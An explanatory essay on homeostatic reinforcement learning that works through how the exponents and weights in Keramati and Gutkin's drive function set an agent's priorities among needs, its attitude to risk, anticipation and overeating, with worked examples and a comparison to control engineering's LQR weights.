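# How exponents and weights in drive functions set an agent's priorities

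## What a drive function is and which choices it contains

A drive function is a rule that turns the condition of a body into a single number, called the drive. An animal's body needs food, water, salt and warmth, for example, while a robot's needs charge in its battery. The drive is lowest when the body has neither too little nor too much of anything, and it rises as the body moves away from that condition. Anything that lowers the drive counts as a reward, and anything that raises it as a punishment. Neuroscientists use drive functions to explain how animals learn to look after themselves, and AI researchers use them to build agents that do the same. This approach is called homeostatic reinforcement learning, and it combines an account of learning with a much older account of bodily regulation.

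### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the agent is in some state (everything about the present situation that bears on what to do), takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, which is a number. It learns a policy, a rule for picking an action in every state, and the best policy is the one with the largest expected total reward over time. Later reward usually counts for less. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017), a survey of the field, gives the standard formulation, in which each further step into the future multiplies reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

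In standard theory, the designer of a model chooses the reward before the algorithm starts learning, as *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out. This is easy for a board game, where a win can score 1 and a loss 0. But nobody has specified the reward for an animal, so a theory of animal learning has to explain where it comes from.

### Homeostasis and Hull's theory of drive

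Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood glucose within narrow bounds. Each such quantity is an internal variable, and the value at which the body does best is its setpoint. An organism never recovers from some departures from a setpoint, such as a body temperature above 45 °C (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*). Keramati and Gutkin had already proposed their drive function in *A reinforcement learning theory for homeostatic regulation* (2011). The 2014 paper starts from a gap in the classical models of regulation, which include a corrective response to a deficit ("go eat") but do not explain how an animal turns that response into a workable plan in an uncertain world.

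In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that if an animal responds to a stimulus and one of its needs shrinks directly afterwards, the stimulus becomes more likely to evoke the same response next time. Hull defined a need as a deficit or an excess relative to the conditions that survival requires. In his theory, a need produces drive, a general state of activation that strengthens all of the animal's habits at once.

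Hull never quite settled whether reinforcement depends on reducing a need or reducing the sensation that goes with it, such as hunger pangs. Gondra (2006), in *El refuerzo en los Principios de conducta de Clark L. Hull*, traced the question through Hull's notebooks and found that *Principles of Behavior* itself wavers between the two. Part of the difficulty was that a meal has to be digested before it removes the need for food. When Hull restated his system in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949*, he defined reinforcement in terms of the sensation.

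The same restatement includes a curve for how the hunger drive grows. The drive rises in roughly a straight line for the first three hours without food, nearly levels off, climbs again to a peak at about 59 hours, and then declines as starvation weakens the animal. By around 100 hours it is barely strong enough to produce a response. The curve does not translate directly into a modern drive function because it plots drive against hours without food rather than the size of a deficit. Still, Hull treated the shape of drive as something to measure, and later theorists replaced his irregular curve with a smooth formula and two exponents.

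Drive reduction dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s but later met objections. Animals eat and drink before they lack anything. People work for money, which doesn't itself reduce any bodily drive. Food delivered straight into a vein relieves the need but doesn't reinforce behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin answer the first two objections by combining Hull's idea with reinforcement learning. An agent can then act on predicted needs and learn to value the signals and actions that lead to food. To answer the third, they suppose that the brain estimates the benefit of food from its taste and smell, so food that is never tasted gets an estimate of zero.

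### From deviations to one number

Suppose a hungry and thirsty animal has energy 4 units below its setpoint and water 3 units below its setpoint. These distances are the animal's deviations, x_1 = 4 and x_2 = 3. A deviation is positive whether the variable is above or below its setpoint, and it is called a deficit when the variable is below.

A drive function combines the energy deficit of 4 and the water deficit of 3 into a single number, the drive. Adding them gives 7. Treating them as the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle and taking the length of the longest side gives 5. The drive-reduction reward is the drive before an outcome minus the drive after it. If the animal eats a meal that restores all 4 units of energy, only the water deficit remains, so the drive falls to 3 under either rule. The reward is 4 under the addition rule and 2 under the triangle rule. A meal twice as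 large would leave the animal 4 units above its energy setpoint instead of 4 below, so the reward would be zero under either rule.

In a typical simulation, each internal variable falls a little with every step and rises sharply when the agent consumes the matching resource. These variables must be part of the state the agent perceives. Otherwise, a drink of water would be worth a great deal on one occasion and nothing on the next, and nothing the agent could perceive would explain the difference.

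Both of the rules above meet the requirements that Yoshida and colleagues place on a drive function, namely that it has its minimum at the setpoint and increases steadily away from it. A great many other rules meet them too. Moerland and colleagues remark that one is free to choose any measure of distance. Most of the agents in their survey use a weighted sum, with a factor for the importance of each variable, whereas Keramati and Gutkin leave out the weights and introduce two exponents. One formula covers both:

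D = (Σ w_i x_i^n)^(1/m)

Working from the inside outwards, one raises each deviation to the power n, multiplies it by its weight, adds up the results and takes the m-th root of the sum. With n = m = 1 and equal weights this is the plain sum, or city-block distance. With n = m = 2 it is the Euclidean distance of the triangle. (Readers who go back to the papers should be warned that Keramati and Gutkin attach the name "Euclidean" to the case m = n = 1, which is a slip, and that Yoshida and colleagues swap the two letters.)

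The parameters do different jobs:

- The weight w_i sets how much a deviation in variable i counts against deviations in the others. Leaving the weights out does not remove them, because the units then do their work. If a modeller switches the water scale from decilitres to centilitres, every water deviation becomes ten times as large, which for n = 1 amounts to multiplying the weight of water by ten.
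- The inner exponent n sets how far large deviations outweigh small ones. For n = 1 the hungry and thirsty animal's deviations contribute 4 and 3 to the sum. For n = 4 they contribute 256 and 81, and hunger makes up three quarters of the total.
- The outer exponent m acts on the total, after the comparison between needs is over. It never alters which of two internal states has the higher drive, only by how much. That still matters as soon as an agent faces gambles or plans over several steps, because it then averages or adds rewards and their sizes come into play.

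The exponents together determine the curvature, which is how fast the drive steepens as a deviation grows. For a single variable with deviation x and weight 1, the formula reduces to D = x^(n/m), so only the ratio matters. If n/m = 1, the tenth unit of hunger adds as much drive as the first. If n/m = 2, going from a deviation of 1 to 2 adds 3 to the drive and going from 9 to 10 adds 19, so a deficit becomes more urgent to the agent as it grows. If the ratio is below 1, each further unit adds less drive, so another loss matters little to an agent that is already starving. Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1 because four patterns of animal behaviour then follow from the formula.

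### Norms and equal-drive contours

A norm is a rule for measuring the length of an arrow, here the arrow from the setpoint to the body's current condition. Among other requirements, stretching the arrow to twice its length must double the norm. When n and m are equal and at least 1, the drive function is a norm. When n is at least 1 and m differs from it, the drive is that norm raised to the power n/m. The formula therefore contains two separate choices. The weights and n determine the norm, which ranks internal states from better to worse, and the ratio n/m sets how drive grows as the norm increases.

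The ranking is easiest to see on a plot with the energy level on one axis, the water level on the other, and the setpoint in the middle. Here the two levels have equal weights. An equal-drive contour joins all internal states that have the same drive, as a contour line on a hiking map joins places at the same altitude. An agent that cares only about its drive is indifferent between any two points on the same contour.

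For n = 1 the contours are diamonds with their corners on the axes. Along each edge, one unit of energy trades for one unit of water, however hungry or thirsty the animal is. For n = 2 the contours are circles, and the hungrier the animal is relative to its thirst, the more water it will give up for a unit of energy. As n becomes very large, the contours approach squares with sides parallel to the axes, and drive depends almost entirely on the larger deviation. A very hungry animal can then become thirstier with almost no increase in drive until its thirst is nearly as great as its hunger.

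Suppose an animal has an energy deficit of 4 units and no water deficit. The point on its contour where the two deficits are equal is 2 units of each for n = 1, about 2.8 for n = 2, and just under 4 for very large n. A second animal lacks 3 units of both. It is worse off than the first for n = 1 and n = 2, but for n = 3 the first is worse off, because 4 cubed is 64 and twice 3 cubed is only 54. Changing the exponent from 2 to 3 therefore reverses the answer to the substantive question of whether one severe need is worse than two moderate ones.

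Unequal weights narrow the contours along the axis of the more heavily weighted variable, because a smaller deviation there produces the same drive. The amount of narrowing depends on the exponent n, so a weight cannot be interpreted without knowing n. If water has four times the weight of energy, the diamond at n = 1 is a quarter as wide in the water direction as in the energy direction. The circle at n = 2 becomes an ellipse half as wide in the water direction, and the contour at n = 10 is only about 13 per cent narrower. The outer exponent changes the drive value of each contour but not its shape.

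Some further choices are built into the formula without a symbol of their own. The formula uses absolute deviations, so a body two degrees too hot has the same drive as one two degrees too cold, even if one is more dangerous. All variables share one exponent, and the setpoints are fixed. Keramati and Gutkin list the restrictive form of the function and the fixed setpoint among the assumptions that later work might relax. Weights can also change. Moerland and colleagues describe an agent whose weights depend on its current internal levels and on priorities that it can adjust as it learns, for instance to favour resources that are hard to find.

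### What the setpoints leave open

Keramati and Gutkin prove the theory's central mathematical result, which is that if an agent discounts future reward (γ below 1), a policy that maximises the discounted sum of drive-reduction rewards also minimises the discounted sum of future drive. Seeking reward is then the same objective as keeping the body near its setpoints, with the drive function defining what counts as near. The result does not depend on particular exponents or weights. Two agents with identical bodies and setpoints, one with n = 1 and one with n = 10, can each minimise their own drive perfectly and still leave different needs unmet in the same drought.

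Reward engineering means choosing or adjusting a reward function by hand so that the trained agent behaves as its designer wants. An engineer whose robot drives into walls might add a penalty for collisions, retrain it, see that it now hardly moves, and lower the penalty. Homeostatic reinforcement learning is appealing partly because it seems to avoid this manual tuning. Yoshida and colleagues present it as a way for agents to learn to meet several needs without a reward system defined outside their own bodies. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which applies the approach to agents that can perceive each other's internal states, argues that homeostatic parameters are not arbitrary, since the agent's viability depends on them.

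It is convincing that biology, rather than the modeller, determines an animal's setpoints, because a body that settles at the wrong temperature dies. This is much less clear for the exponents, m and n. Keramati and Gutkin call them free parameters, although they also suggest that evolution may tune them. If it does, biologists could discover the right values for each species. A robot has no evolutionary history, so someone has to choose its exponents.

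Setpoints give an agent a target for each of its needs, but an agent with several needs and limited time will nearly always be missing at least one target. The exponents and weights determine which deviation matters most. It is unclear whether survival, or some other fact about the body, can determine their values, or whether choosing them is a form of reward engineering.

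## Keramati and Gutkin's exponents and the four behaviours they produce

The two exponents came into homeostatic reinforcement learning as a way of making the theory fit what animals do. Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), a short conference paper, list four patterns that their drive function reproduces:

- A larger portion of food is more rewarding than a smaller one.
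- The same portion is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.
- The same portion is less rewarding to an animal that also has some other need, such as thirst.
- Between a certain portion and a gamble with the same average, the animal takes the certain portion.

Three years later, Keramati and Gutkin repeated the list in the full version of the theory. They leave every weight at 1, require n > m > 1 and present all four patterns as consequences of that condition. However, the individual patterns require quite different conditions. The effect of portion size holds for almost any exponents, and the effect of thirst on the value of food depends only on m.

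### What a little relief is worth

Call the sum inside the root S, so that S = Σ w_i x_i^n and D = S^(1/m). If the animal relieves need j by a tiny amount, its drive falls by that amount multiplied by

(n/m) w_j x_j^(n−1) S^(1/m−1)

This is the marginal value of relief, or the slope of the drive function in the direction of need j. Adding it up over every bite of a meal gives the meal's total reward. The factor x_j^(n−1) depends only on the need the animal is relieving, whereas S^(1/m−1) depends on all its needs.

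For any positive exponents, every factor in the expression is positive while the animal is below its setpoint, so each extra bite adds reward and larger portions are worth more. As evidence, Keramati and Gutkin cite results from progressive ratio schedules, in which a rat has to press a lever more times for each successive reward. The number of presses at which the rat gives up, its breakpoint, is higher when the reward is bigger.

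Reward grows with portion size only up to the setpoint. With an energy deficit of 4 and n/m = 2, a portion of 2 units gives a reward of 12 and a portion of 4 gives 16, but a portion of 6 gives only 12 and a portion of 10 gives −20. Keramati and Gutkin offer this rise and fall as a testable prediction. Earlier models multiplied portion size by the animal's level of deprivation, so their reward increases linearly with portion size and never falls.

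### Hunger raises the value of food and thirst lowers it

For deprivation to raise reward, the marginal value of relief has to increase as the deficit x_j grows. Differentiating once more shows that it does so exactly when

(n − 1) R + (n/m − 1) w_j x_j^n > 0

where R is the part of S that comes from all the other needs. In an animal that is hungry and has no other need, R is zero and the condition comes down to n > m. In an animal with several needs, the term with R matters too, and it is positive when n > 1. The requirement n > m > 1 therefore guarantees the deprivation effect everywhere below the setpoint. Rats show the effect in the same lever-pressing task, where longer food deprivation raises the breakpoint.

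Thirst affects the marginal value of food only through S, which is raised to the power 1/m − 1. If m is greater than 1, this power is negative, so the value of food falls as thirst grows. If m equals 1, the power is zero and thirst does not change the value of food. If m is less than 1, thirst would make food more valuable. The inner exponent does not change the direction of the effect.

Suppose an animal with n = 4, m = 2 and equal weights has a food deficit of 3 and eats one unit. If its water deficit is 1, its drive falls from √82 to √17, a reward of 4.93. If its water deficit is 3, its drive falls from √162 to √97, a reward of 2.88. Setting m to 1 removes the square root and makes the reward 65 in both cases.

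The table extends the example to other exponents. Each entry is the reward for eating one unit of food. Only entries in the same row are comparable, because changing the exponents also changes the scale of the drive.

| Exponents | Food deficit 3, no thirst | Food deficit 6, no thirst | Food deficit 3, water deficit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 4, m = 2 | 5.00 | 11.00 | 2.88 |
| n = 4, m = 3 | 1.81 | 2.35 | 0.86 |
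| n = 2, m = 1 | 5.00 | 11.00 | 5.00 |
| n = 2, m = 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| n = 1, m = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| n = 3, m = 4 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

A sum of squares (n = 2, m = 1) makes food more valuable to a hungrier animal, but thirst has no effect on that value. With Euclidean distance (n = m = 2), thirst lowers the value of food, but an animal with no other need gets the same reward from a mouthful whether it is slightly hungry or starving. Euclidean distance is perhaps the most natural measure of distance, but it fails Keramati and Gutkin's condition that n be strictly greater than m. The failure is only partial, because greater hunger still raises the value of food when the animal has a second need. With a water deficit of 3, a unit of food is worth 0.64 at a food deficit of 3 and 0.88 at a food deficit of 6.

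A good deal of evidence suggests that needs inhibit one another. Keramati and Gutkin report that thirst impairs animals' responses for food, hunger suppresses their responses for water, and a stronger appetite for calcium weakens the appetite for phosphorus. They compare this pattern to complementary goods in economics, such as cake and coffee, each of which is much more enjoyable with the other. Yoshida and colleagues add that inhibition appears only under certain drive functions, and the derivation shows that these are the ones with m > 1.

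The marginal values of food and water both contain the factor S^(1/m−1), which cancels when the animal compares them, so inhibition from the outer exponent doesn't explain why a thirsty animal chooses water over food. Inhibition matters when the animal weighs food against something outside the drive function, such as the effort of pressing a lever. An animal with m > 1 should stop working for food sooner when it is also thirsty, even if only food is available.

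Extra hunger can strengthen an animal's habitual search for water while making the water itself less rewarding. In the 2011 paper, Keramati and Gutkin suppose that an animal acting out of habit stores a value for each action but doesn't record which outcome the action produces. When its needs change, the best it can do is multiply every stored value by the ratio of its new drive to its old one. According to Keramati and Gutkin, this shortcut is accurate only if all deficits grow in the same proportion. Suppose a thirsty animal with a water deficit of 3 becomes equally hungry. With n = 4 and m = 2, its drive rises from 9 to 12.7, so all its habits become about 1.4 times as strong, including those that lead to water. Yet the reward for a unit of water, recalculated for the new deficits, drops from 5 to 2.88.

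### Misprints in the condition

Sources give conflicting versions of the condition on the exponents. The 2011 paper has the same formula as above, with n inside the sum and m as the root, but prints the condition as m > n > 2. The exponents in the bottom row of the table (n = 3, m = 4) satisfy that inequality, yet with them a hungrier animal gets less reward from its food, the opposite of what Keramati and Gutkin claim, so n and m must be swapped in the printed condition. The lower bound of 2 is also stricter than necessary, as 1 is enough for all four patterns.

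The 2014 article gives the condition n > m > 1, which agrees with the derivation. Keramati and Gutkin's mistake about the term "Euclidean" seems to have entered the article late. In their revised manuscript, Euclidean distance corresponds to the value 2, and the lower bound on the exponents is also 2. Both values became 1 in print, and my guess is that somebody corrected the bound and changed the neighbouring statement with it. The printed inequality for inhibition also has the wrong sign. It gives other needs a positive effect on reward, whereas the text describes a negative one. The 2011 version has the correct sign.

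Yoshida and colleagues swap the two letters, so their condition, m > n > 1, agrees with the 2014 article's. In both, the power inside the sum must be greater than the degree of the root outside it.

### Risk aversion

Risk aversion requires the same inequality as the deprivation effect. If each additional unit of hunger adds more drive than the one before, then each additional unit of food removes less drive than the one before. The second half of a large meal is therefore worth less than the first, so an even chance of a large meal or nothing is worth less than a certain meal of half the size. Economists call such a utility function concave. For an animal with a single need, no choice of exponents can produce one effect without the other, so finding only one of them in such an animal would be evidence against the whole family of functions.

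An animal with an energy deficit of 4 can either take 2 units of food for certain, which leaves a deficit of 2, or gamble at even odds on 4 units or nothing, which leaves a deficit of 0 or 4. The average deficit is 2 either way. With n/m = 2, the certain portion leaves a drive of 4 and the gamble leaves an expected drive of 8 (the average of 16 and 0), so the animal takes the certain portion. With n/m = 1, both options leave an expected drive of 2, so the animal is indifferent. With n/m = 1/2, the certain portion leaves a drive of 1.41 and the gamble leaves an expected drive of 1, so the animal gambles.

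The ratio n/m determines an animal's attitude to risk only when the animal has one need. If an animal with n = m = 2 also has a water deficit of 3, which neither option changes, the certain portion leaves a drive of √(4 + 9) = 3.61, while the coin toss leaves 5 or 3, an average of 4. The animal is indifferent to risk when it is only hungry, but thirst makes it risk-averse. With n = 2 and m = 4, the ratio is 1/2, and an animal that is only hungry takes the coin toss. At a water deficit of 3, it prefers the certain portion, which leaves a drive of 1.90, compared with an average of 1.98 for the coin toss. An animal is neutral about food gambles regardless of its other needs only if its drive is the plain sum of its deficits (n = m = 1).

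Keramati and Gutkin tested risk aversion in a simulation modelled on place-preference experiments, in which an animal shows what it likes by where it spends its time. On each trial, their agent can stay in its current compartment or move to the other. One compartment always provides 2 units of energy, while the other provides 8 units with probability 0.25. Both provide an average of 2 units per trial, the same amount the agent uses. The agent starts at its setpoint and learns to prefer the certain compartment. Keramati and Gutkin explain that frequent small deviations from the setpoint are better than rare drastic ones, which might threaten an animal's life.

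The result is correct, but it is a weak test of the exponents. An agent that starts at its setpoint and stays in the certain compartment takes in exactly what it spends, so its drive stays at zero, and no policy can do better under any exponents. In the risky compartment, one trial would take the agent 2 units below its setpoint or 6 units above it. Even an agent with n/m = 1/2, which gambles when it is hungry, should therefore settle in the certain compartment. The exponents would matter only if the agent had fallen far below its setpoint. For example, for an agent with a linear drive (n/m = 1) that looks one trial ahead, the certain compartment remains the better choice until the deficit reaches 6 units. A sharper test would start the agent well below its setpoint, where Keramati and Gutkin's inequality for risk aversion applies.

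### Gains and losses

The curvature that makes an animal cautious about gains also makes it cautious about losses. Suppose the animal with a deficit of 4 and n/m = 2 must either lose 2 more units for certain or toss a coin between losing 4 and losing nothing. The certain loss leaves a drive of 36. The coin toss leaves 64 or 16, with an average of 40, so the animal accepts the certain loss. By contrast, in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of human choice, people typically avoid gambles over moderate gains but accept them over comparable losses.

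Keramati and Gutkin concede that their function does not account for such an asymmetry between gains and losses, and suggest that a more general form might. Changing the exponents cannot produce the asymmetry, at least for an animal with a single need, because lowering n/m below 1 makes the animal gamble over gains as well as losses.

Yoshida and colleagues describe the theory as compatible with prospect theory because its agents are both risk-averse and loss-averse. Loss aversion, meaning that a loss counts for more than an equal gain, does follow from n > m. At a deficit of 4 and n/m = 2, losing 2 units adds 20 to the drive and gaining 2 units removes only 12. But the agents lack the willingness to gamble over losses that prospect theory also describes. Keramati and Gutkin also warned in 2011 against extending the model to money, which has no setpoint in the body. This seriously limits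 comparisons with prospect theory, whose best-known experiments are about money.

### Anticipation and overeating

Two results in the papers that are not on the list of four also depend on the exponents. One concerns anticipation. Animals that have learned to associate a signal with cold begin to shiver at the signal, and their temperature rises above normal before the cold arrives. In Keramati and Gutkin's example, the cold will lower the animal's temperature by l degrees, and shivering beforehand can raise it by k degrees. If the animal shivers, it is k degrees too warm before the cold and l − k degrees too cold during it, and then its temperature returns to normal.

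The equivalence between maximising reward and minimising drive makes it easy to find the best k. Each reward is the difference between two successive drives, so most terms in the discounted sum combine. Keramati and Gutkin show that what remains is

D_0 − (1 − γ)(D_1 + γ D_2 + γ² D_3 + …)

where D_0 is the drive at the start and D_1, D_2 and so on are the drives after each step. The animal cannot change D_0, and as long as γ is below 1 it does best by keeping the sum in brackets small. In the shivering example, this means making k^(n/m) + γ (l − k)^(n/m) as small as possible.

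Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the animal should warm itself by half the expected drop, provided that γ is close to 1. This anticipatory shivering requires n > m, which makes drive grow more than in proportion to the deviation. If the drop is 2 degrees and γ is 0.9, the best amount of advance warming is 0.95 degrees with n/m = 2 and 0.84 degrees with n/m = 4/3. With n/m = 1, the animal should wait for the cold, because each degree of early warming adds a full unit of drive now and removes only 0.9 of a unit later. It should also wait if n/m is below 1, because one large deviation then produces less drive than two small ones.

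Keramati and Gutkin also simulate overeating. They model very palatable food by adding a constant T to the drive-reduction reward, and the agent receives T whether or not it needs the food. Agents begin 50 units below the setpoint. Those with ordinary food return to the setpoint, while those with tasty food of the same nutritional value settle above it. When both foods are available, the agents prefer the tasty one and again end up above the setpoint.

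They also show algebraically that the bonus works like a higher setpoint. If each portion contains K units of nutrition and carries a bonus of T, the setpoint effectively rises by T/(2K). With portions of 1 unit and a bonus of 6, the agent behaves as though its setpoint were 3 units higher. The agent stops there because each unit above the true setpoint adds more drive than the last, until the bonus no longer makes up for the increase. Their algebra squares the deviation and so applies to n/m = 2, although the article labels the case "m/n = 1".

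With n/m = 1, each unit of food beyond the setpoint adds exactly 1 to the drive, no matter how much the agent has already eaten. The same bonus of 6 per unit always outweighs that increase, so the agent never has a reason to stop. A bonus smaller than 1 would not cause it to overeat at all. The curvature therefore determines whether a temptation unrelated to any need leads to a limited excess, an unlimited one or none.

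### Stepping back from the brink

By contrast, the exponents made little difference in one set of simulations. In these simulations, Keramati and Gutkin asked how an animal that learns by trial and error could come to avoid internal states it cannot survive.

Their agent has a single internal variable with a setpoint of 0. On each trial it moves the variable up or down by one unit. At first it has not yet learned the value of either action in any state, so it chooses at random. The chance of taking the same action z times in a row is 2^(−z), which is about one in a thousand for ten steps, so the agent will probably turn back before it goes far. Each step away from the setpoint also brings a punishment, which makes the agent less likely to repeat that step when it returns to the same state. Over time it drifts towards the setpoint without exploring the extremes.

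Keramati and Gutkin's manuscript lists the exponents for the main simulation as n = 4 and, apparently, m = 3, though the published caption omits m. The ratio n/m would then be 4/3, a fairly gentle curvature. One agent started at a deviation of 30 and made a million moves without going beyond 40. Another 100,000 agents started at the same point and made 1,500 moves each. Their average internal state converged to the setpoint, and the spread around it levelled off. The largest deviation any agent in this group reached was 61.

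Keramati and Gutkin then started agents at the setpoint, altered the rate of exploration, set the discount factor to 0 and to 1, and replaced the drive function with the plain one, m = n = 1. The agents avoided extreme deviations every time. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that a boundary exists regardless of the exponents and the other parameters, which affect only how quickly the agents converge and how often they visit each state.

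For the exponents, this conclusion rests on comparing only two cases. With a single internal variable, only the ratio n/m matters, and the two ratios were about 4/3 and 1. The agent with the ratio of 1 also started at the setpoint, while the other started 30 units away. Agents with ratios of 2 or 1/2 could behave differently, particularly in how fast they learn. The boundary is also not a hard limit, because it comes from the small probability of a long run of bad moves. A larger population would presumably contain an agent that went further than 61. If a deviation of 50 had been fatal, at least one of the 100,000 agents would have died. The number of survivors would then depend on how often agents visit each state, which Keramati and Gutkin allow the parameters to change.

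The exponents matter so little here because the agent has one need and the results of its two actions are certain. Under any drive function that increases with distance from the setpoint, one action lowers the drive and the other raises it whenever the agent is away from the setpoint. The exponents can change which action is best only when the agent has to weigh deviations against each other, whether hunger and thirst, a deviation now and one later, or the possible results of a gamble.

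## Hunger against thirst: how weights, units and exponents choose

Suppose an animal has a food deficit of 3 and a water deficit of 2, and it can have one unit of either. Eating would leave deficits of 2 and 2, while drinking would leave 3 and 1. With equal weights and n = 1, both options reduce the total from 5 to 4, so the animal is indifferent. With n = 2 it eats, because eating lowers the sum of squares from 13 to 8 and drinking lowers it only to 10.

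A heavier weight on water can reverse this. Let w be the weight of water divided by the weight of food. Taking the weight of food as 1, eating lowers the sum inside the root by 3^n − 2^n, and drinking lowers it by w(2^n − 1). The animal therefore drinks only if

w > (3^n − 2^n)/(2^n − 1)

The table shows this critical weight for several exponents, and what an animal chooses if its drive function weights water three times as heavily as food. The third column gives the critical weight for a choice between a tiny bite and an equally tiny sip.

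| n | Critical weight, whole unit | Critical weight, tiny portion | Choice of a whole unit if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | water |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 | water |
| 3 | 2.71 | 2.25 | water |
| 4 | 4.33 | 3.38 | food |
| 10 | 56.7 | 38.4 | food |

A designer who sets w = 3 presumably wants the animal to put water first, and it does until n reaches about 3.2. Above that, it eats instead, even though the weight is unchanged. For large n, the critical weight grows roughly as (3/2)^n, the ratio of the two deficits raised to the power n. A large enough exponent therefore overrides any fixed weight, and the animal addresses its largest deficit first.

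Exponents below 1 have the opposite effect. At n = 1/2 the critical weight is 0.77, so an animal with equal weights drinks. It attends to the smaller deficit because the last units of relief are worth the most.

### Exchange rates and priorities

For tiny portions, the marginal value of relief decides. Dividing its value for need i by its value for need j leaves

(w_i/w_j)(x_i/x_j)^(n−1)

This is the exchange rate between the needs, meaning the amount of relief from need j that is worth as much as one small unit of relief from need i. With equal weights, a bite of food is worth 1.5 sips of water of the same size to the animal in the example when n = 2, and 3.4 sips when n = 4. On the plot of energy against water, the exchange rate is the slope of the equal-drive contour at the animal's current position.

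Whole units give higher critical weights because a unit is a large portion for this animal. One unit of water halves its thirst, so the second half of the drink is worth much less than the first. A unit of food removes only a third of its hunger, so the value of the food falls less as the animal eats.

The exchange rate also works as a priority rule. If bites and sips are equally easy to get, the animal should serve whichever need has the larger w_i x_i^(n−1). For n above 1, this quantity shrinks as the need is relieved, and eventually it falls to the level of the other need's. The animal then alternates between eating and drinking, keeping the two deficits in a fixed proportion. If water has four times the weight of food, the food deficit stays at 4 times the water deficit for n = 2, 1.6 times for n = 4 and 1.2 times for n = 10. Unequal weights therefore keep the deficits unequal, but less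 so as the exponent rises.

At n = 1, the sizes of the deficits don't affect the choice, and the animal serves the need with the heavier weight until that need is gone. An animal that puts slightly more weight on water would quench a mild thirst before it ate, even if it were starving. Most of the artificial agents in Moerland and colleagues' survey use a weighted sum, so anyone who gives such an agent weights of 1.1 and 1 is ranking one need strictly above the other, probably without meaning to.

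### When the outer exponent matters

The outer exponent m does not appear in the critical weight or the exchange rate because it never changes which internal state has the higher drive. With n = 2 and w = 3, eating leaves a sum of 16 and drinking leaves 12. When m = 2, the drives are 4 and 3.46. When m = 4, they are 2 and 1.86, so the animal drinks in both cases. An observer could not work out m from only immediate, certain and equally easy choices.

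The value of m matters when the animal weighs its drive against a penalty measured on another scale. Suppose the food is at its feet and the water is up a slope, with a penalty of 0.6 for the climb. With m = 1, the reward is 5 for eating and 9 for drinking, or 8.4 after the penalty, so the animal climbs to the water. With m = 2, the rewards are 0.58 and 1.12. Subtracting the penalty leaves 0.52 for drinking, so the animal eats. A designer could reduce the penalty to suit the smaller rewards, but no single conversion factor is right for all levels of need, because a square root compresses large sums more than small ones.

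The value of m can also change the animal's choice when an outcome is uncertain. Suppose the weights are equal, n = 2, and the animal can choose between one unit of food for certain and an even chance of three units or nothing. The certain unit leaves a sum of 8, and the gamble leaves 4 or 13, an average of 8.5. When m = 1, drive equals the sum, so the animal takes the certain unit. When m = 2, drive is the square root of the sum. The certain unit then leaves a drive of 2.83 and the gamble an average of 2.80, so the animal gambles.

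### No drive function is unweighted

A second modeller might measure the same animal's water in half-units and also set every weight to 1, so both modellers would describe their functions as unweighted. The water deficit is now 4, and drinking a full unit lowers it to 2. Drinking therefore reduces the sum by 4^n − 2^n, while eating still reduces it by 3^n − 2^n. In the second model the animal drinks at every positive n, whereas in the first it eats at every n above 1, even though its condition is the same in both.

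Halving the unit used to measure water has the same effect as multiplying water's weight by 2^n, which is 2 for n = 1, 4 for n = 2 and 16 for n = 4. A modeller who uses the smaller unit can restore the original behaviour by dividing the weight by the same factor. Neither version is more neutral. Food and water could both be measured in grams, but no common unit makes a degree of fever equal to a gram of salt. A modeller who gives all needs equal weights is therefore still setting priorities through the choice of units.

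Researchers sometimes leave the weights out on purpose. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) extend Keramati and Gutkin's theory to continuous time without priority coefficients. They omit them because intuitions and theoretical results are then easier to obtain, and because their agent learns for itself how much of each resource its surroundings contain. They contrast this with an earlier model by Konidaris and Barto, which gives extra priority to resources that are hard to reach.

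The second reason is only half convincing. An agent can learn that water is scarce and plan its route accordingly, so it doesn't need a weight for that. But it cannot learn by exploring how bad one unit of thirst is compared with one unit of hunger, because the drive function defines that comparison before learning begins.

Konidaris and Barto put each drive on a scale from 0 for total dissatisfaction to 1 for total satiation. With this common scale, the choice of measuring units doesn't affect the result, provided that the designer can define total dissatisfaction for each need. If the designer sets the bottom of the water scale at 4 units below the setpoint rather than 8, each unit of thirst counts twice as much.

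### How control engineers choose weights

Control engineers have the same problem and treat it openly. The linear quadratic regulator is a standard method for designing automatic controllers, for instance to hold an aircraft steady. It describes a system by a list of deviations x and a list of control inputs u, such as the thrust of an engine, and finds the inputs that minimise the total cost

∫ (x′Qx + u′Ru) dt

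Here Q and R are matrices, or tables of weights. If Q has entries only on its diagonal, x′Qx is the sum of the squared deviations, each multiplied by its own weight, which is a drive function with n = 2 and m = 1. Entries off the diagonal can add a penalty for particular combinations of deviations, such as dehydration during a fever. The drive formula has no parameter for this. The second term penalizes effort, and Hespanha explains in *LQR/LQG Optimal Control* that a heavier penalty makes control gentler but leaves larger deviations.

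Under Bryson's rule, the designer chooses the largest acceptable value of each deviation and each input, then sets each initial weight to 1 divided by the square of that value. A variable at its limit then contributes 1 to the cost function. Hespanha notes that this is especially useful when different units make the variables numerically very different.

Suppose the largest acceptable deficits for the animal are 6 units of food and 4 units of water. Bryson's rule gives food a weight of 1/36 and water a weight of 1/16, so w is 2.25. This is above the critical weight of 1.67 for n = 2, so the animal drinks. Measuring water in half-units changes its limit to 8, its weight to 1/64 and its deficit to 4. Thirst still contributes 0.25, and the decision doesn't change.

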